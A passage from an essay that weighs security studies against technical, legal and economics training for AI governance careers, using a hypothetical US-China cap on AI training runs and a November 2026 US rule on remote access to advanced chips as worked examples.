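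GovAI has made similar choices. Zachary Bernstein spent 20 years in US national security and intelligence before becoming a Research Scholar, and Rebecca Hersman, a Senior Research Scholar who isn't in the table, ran the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction. A security studies degree may help someone start such a career, but a new graduate can't offer experience like theirs, which took years to build.

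An IR degree can also lead to work outside geopolitics. Zaheed Kara, the only scholar counted under IR, has a master's in public policy and international organisations from a school of international affairs. He led work on AI and nuclear security at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and now studies how AI companies manage risk. Michela Barbieri, who studies the same subject, has a doctorate in pure mathematics, and Jonas Freund, who leads the team, has a doctorate in law.

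Even work that resembles arms control attracts people from computing. Mauricio Baker and Anjay Friedman of RAND supervise research on verifying international AI agreements for MATS, another fellowship programme. They list arms control as useful expertise, alongside cybersecurity, computer science, machine learning and hardware. Both have computer science degrees.

### The missing applicants

Like the list of CSET's staff, these counts leave out everyone the institutes turned down, so they can't show whether an IR degree helps or hurts. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 20 places and one place goes to an IR graduate. What that means depends on how many IR graduates applied:

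| IR graduates who applied | Their success rate | Success rate of everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 2% | 2% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 2.4% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the same single success could mean IR graduates did better than others, equally well, or much worse.

Larger collections of biographies have the same gap. Christopher Clay analysed more than 600 profiles from nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including those at GovAI and IAPS, but everyone in them had been admitted. More than 10% went on to another fellowship, so adding cohorts together can also count the same person twice. Calvin Duff, the British diplomat in the IAPS group, had already been a fellow at GovAI. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, reported 3,700 applicants for its 2026 AI safety fellowship. It describes a fellow with a doctorate in international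 affairs, but a reader would also need to know how many applicants had studied the subject to tell whether they were admitted more often than others.

Applicants' degrees alone wouldn't show whether IR training helps people get fellowships, because IR graduates may be more likely than others to have worked in government, and that experience could be what gets them in. GovAI is well placed to make a fair comparison by checking whether IR graduates score higher on its work tests than applicants with other degrees and the same number of years in policy. Even a higher score might partly reflect the kind of student who chooses IR.

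## Two policy tasks, and what technical, legal and economics training adds

Security studies graduates are well prepared for the political side of AI governance but poorly prepared for the measurements it depends on. Negotiating a limit on large AI training runs and controlling exports of AI chips both show this difference.

### Limiting large training runs

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may train an AI system using more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual additions or multiplications. To recognize a violation, negotiators need to know how many chips it would take, and for how long. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips are often idle while data is moved to them, so assume they average 40% of that speed. One chip then does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days,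 or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A violator with only 10,000 chips would need more than nine months.

**Defining the limit** takes knowledge of machine learning. A developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, call the model finished, and then keep training it as a new project, so the agreement has to say whether later training counts. Negotiators also have to choose the number. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and ways to verify them. Four set a limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. More efficient methods let developers build equally dangerous systems with less computing, so the limit may have to be lowered over time. A treaty lawyer could draft a way to do this without renegotiating the whole agreement.

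**Declaring** is more familiar to an arms control specialist. Each government would list its data centres, chips and large training runs, much as nuclear powers have exchanged lists of missiles and bombers. The specialist knows that counting rules are often deliberate simplifications. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

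The specialist would have to learn why a correct chip count isn't enough. If an operator declares that 29,000 chips ran at 30% of their top speed for 100 days, the declared total is about 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is under the limit. If the chips actually ran at 40%, the operator reached the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the unsolved problems. Inspectors need to estimate how efficiently a group of chips could run a given job and how much power that would draw.

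Counting the chips calls for people who can follow sales records and supply chains, including economists. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for more than 30 groups of 29,000.

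Larger secret sites are easier to find, so the chance of detection depends on the limit the negotiators chose. The table repeats the same calculation for the range of proposed limits. The last column uses Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s or more.

| Ceiling on one run | Chips needed for 100 days | Could satellites find the site if nobody hid it? |
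|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | Probably not |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | Doubtful |
| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | Probably |
| 10²⁷ operations | 290,000 | Probably |

Cooling equipment explains most of the difference. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. The equipment for 1,000 chips resembles what hospitals and hotels have on their roofs, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but a government might be able to hide 10,000 chips or even 100,000 if it tried. The strictest limit is therefore the hardest to police, and negotiators who don't know this could agree to one that nobody can check.

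Arms control training helps most with **inspection**. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance: security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. States could start on the last three with little preparation, but cheats could probably get round the first three until engineers make substantial progress. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that letting inspectors into data centres can often make up for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

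An early agreement would therefore rely heavily on inspectors, and somebody would have to negotiate how much notice they must give, which rooms they may enter and what equipment they may bring. Arms control specialists know how earlier treaties settled such questions. They would have to learn that the host's fear of spying is harder to address with AI, because a visitor who couldn't carry off a missile might be able to copy a model.

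**Responding to a violation** is the step the technical research covers least. Koopmanschap and Barten don't cover it, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. An arms control specialist would first ask what a country could gain by cheating before anyone notices, and what the other side could credibly do about it. If a site drew more power than its declared work should need, the other side could ask for an explanation, demand another inspection, suspend its own compliance or leave the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

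Old treaties are a poor guide to how quickly to respond to violations, however. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and withdrew in 2019. A 100-day training run would finish long before a dispute like that ended. The specialist would have to design much faster responses, with an engineer's advice on how quickly operators can shut down a site and whether a half-trained model is already dangerous.

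### Is nuclear arms control a good model?

Scholars disagree about how much nuclear history can teach people who work on AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the analogy. Critics of the analogy point out that AI is a general-purpose technology that consists largely of software, that private companies lead its development, and that governments don't agree about its danger the way they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

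Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who study arms control. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree that traditional arms control suits advanced AI badly. Two of the contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel and enforce standards, such as separate hardware, that make military AI recognisable.

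Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locks in one country's lead could fail for the same reason. Hatz also cites Baker's earlier argument that checking compliance with AI agreements might be no harder than with nuclear ones if governments concentrate on chips. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and nobody can recall a trained model after its release.

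*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) combines the two views. It uses nuclear arms control as its main framework for military AI but says that traditional arms control isn't ready for the risks.

How useful nuclear experience is depends on what an AI agreement would limit. A training run on 29,000 chips needs a building, a power supply and hardware from a handful of manufacturers, so experience with nuclear materials and inspections is relevant. A ban on using a model to choose military targets would not limit anything so physical, and the critics are more convincing there. Security studies can teach a student to make this distinction, but only if the student also learns how AI systems work. Without that knowledge, a graduate may propose copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, although Hatz finds that most analyses of this idea warn against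 it.

### The November 2026 chip rule

Export controls are a better test of what the jobs demand today, because the US government already has them. In 2009 and again in 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security took the view that its export rules didn't cover renting out computing power over the internet, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This left a large gap, since a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could rent them in another country.

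The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this gap on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need a licence for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Shipments to American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

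The strategic question is whether the rule will slow China's military use of AI enough to justify the friction with other governments. Security studies graduates should be good at assessing this, including whether the five countries will cooperate and how China will react, for example by imposing controls of its own.

RAND's security scholars have dealt with a more extreme version of the same problem, in which a state thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive lead. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal under which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Its name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither would survive. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers'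 *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this confuses self-defence with aggression. Another article from the same outlet, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), objects that states can't reliably observe how close their rivals are.

The RAND scholars have also offered alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) draws on the Cold War to argue for making the AI industry resilient to help deter conflict. An engineer would be unlikely to come up with these arguments, but the strategy depends on how long an attack on a data centre would delay a rival, and estimating that takes an engineer.

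The first technical question is what counts as a significant amount of computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H100 in the treaty example scores about 16,000 with 16-bit numbers, so the threshold is roughly 750 chips. In 100 days, that many chips could do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, around a fortieth of the treaty limit.

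The threshold also applies across data centres that share work, so someone has to decide when two sites count as one. The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that recommend products to online shoppers. These systems can run on the same chips as a language model, and a data centre's operator may find it hard to tell the two apart without looking at its customers' work.

Lawyers are needed as well, to advise exporters on how much they must find out about a customer and whether the bureau had the power to make the rule in this form. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a bill, passed by the House of Representatives in January 2026, that would let the bureau regulate remote access directly. The November rule instead regulates what buyers do with the chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's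 claims about the legality of earlier deals contestable. Data centres that already serve the affected companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, so many need legal advice now.

Economists can estimate how much revenue American companies will lose and whether Chinese customers will buy more Chinese chips instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes trade-offs between national security and commercial competitiveness. It also notes that a separate US policy of selling H200 chips to China increases the supply there. An economist judging the remote access rule would have to consider both policies, since a Chinese company that can't rent chips abroad may be able to buy some at home.

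The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Experience in economic or national security policy could therefore bring people who want to shape export controls closer to the decision than a job at the Commerce Department, whose bureau issues the licences.

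### Do governments still want arms control specialists?

The signs of demand for arms control specialists are mixed. The US State Department merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus in its 2025 reorganisation, which probably left fewer senior posts for specialists. In November 2026, governments at the UN decided to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Delegations will need people who can negotiate definitions and verification, but foreign ministries can send diplomats and lawyers they already employ.

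Neither event shows how many specialists governments are hiring, so students would be wise to check current vacancies before they pay for a degree centred on arms control. An agreement to limit training runs is still a proposal, while companies and officials must already deal with the chip rule. Verification and export controls require much of the same knowledge of chips, data centres and China, so a student can learn both without making their career depend on a treaty.

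### Four backgrounds as career choices

The four kinds of training let people do different things early on and take different amounts of time. The times below are typical for full-time study in the United States.

| Background | Study after a bachelor's degree | Work a person can do early | What to add later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security studies | Two years for a master's | Analyse rivals' incentives, inspection rights and export controls | Knowledge of chips and AI training; data skills |
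| Technical | None for some jobs; one or two years for a master's; five or six for a doctorate | Test models, measure computing, build monitoring tools | Knowledge of agencies and negotiations; writing for officials |
| Law | Three years, plus a bar exam to practise | Interpret agencies' powers; draft rules and agreements | Knowledge of AI systems and supply chains |
| Economics | One or two years for a master's; five or six for a doctorate | Estimate the costs of rules; analyse trade and market data | Knowledge of AI hardware and of how officials make decisions |

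Technical graduates can work at bodies that test frontier AI, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Testing usually calls for programming skills and experience with language models, and some tests call for knowledge of biology or cybersecurity. Testing also depends on well-designed experiments, so a social scientist with strong quantitative training could contribute.

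Legal training takes longer than a security studies master's and is harder to get on the job, since people can't practise law without the qualification. It suits those who want to work on agency powers or liability, including at specialist research groups such as the Institute for Law and AI.

Economics overlaps more with technical work. An economist with an advanced degree who can handle large datasets can apply for some jobs that most security studies graduates can't, such as CSET's senior data science post. But a doctorate takes about three times as long as a security studies master's.

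The best argument for getting technical training first is that it is harder to add later. A programmer can learn how a congressional committee works by working for one for a year, while few policy staff learn to program well in their spare time. Technical training is also useful because governments tend to adopt broad goals and leave the details to others. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, told agencies to create guidelines for testing dangerous capabilities, but someone still had to decide what the tests should be. Officials can also misjudge a policy if they don't know technical facts, such as that people can modify a finished model with a small fraction of the computing used to train it.

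The research on AI agreements offers some support for this view. Most of the open problems that Baker and colleagues highlight concern hardware or software. But their list leaves out whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, so the open problems look more technical than they are.

The reply is that political and institutional knowledge is scarce too, and that working technology doesn't produce an agreement. The Baruch Plan failed over power and trust. Even perfect sensors would be useless if Beijing refused to let anyone install them. An engineer who had never heard of the bureau's 2009 opinion could easily have designed a chip rule that didn't cover rented computing. This knowledge also takes a long time to acquire at the level that matters, since someone can learn how a bill moves during a year in Congress, but not how to negotiate with China.

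For a student who is good at both and hasn't yet specialised, starting with technical training seems better, because it keeps more jobs open and the student can add a policy fellowship or a short master's later. Someone who already speaks Chinese or has worked in defence policy would probably gain more from a year learning about chips and AI training than from starting again with a computer science degree.
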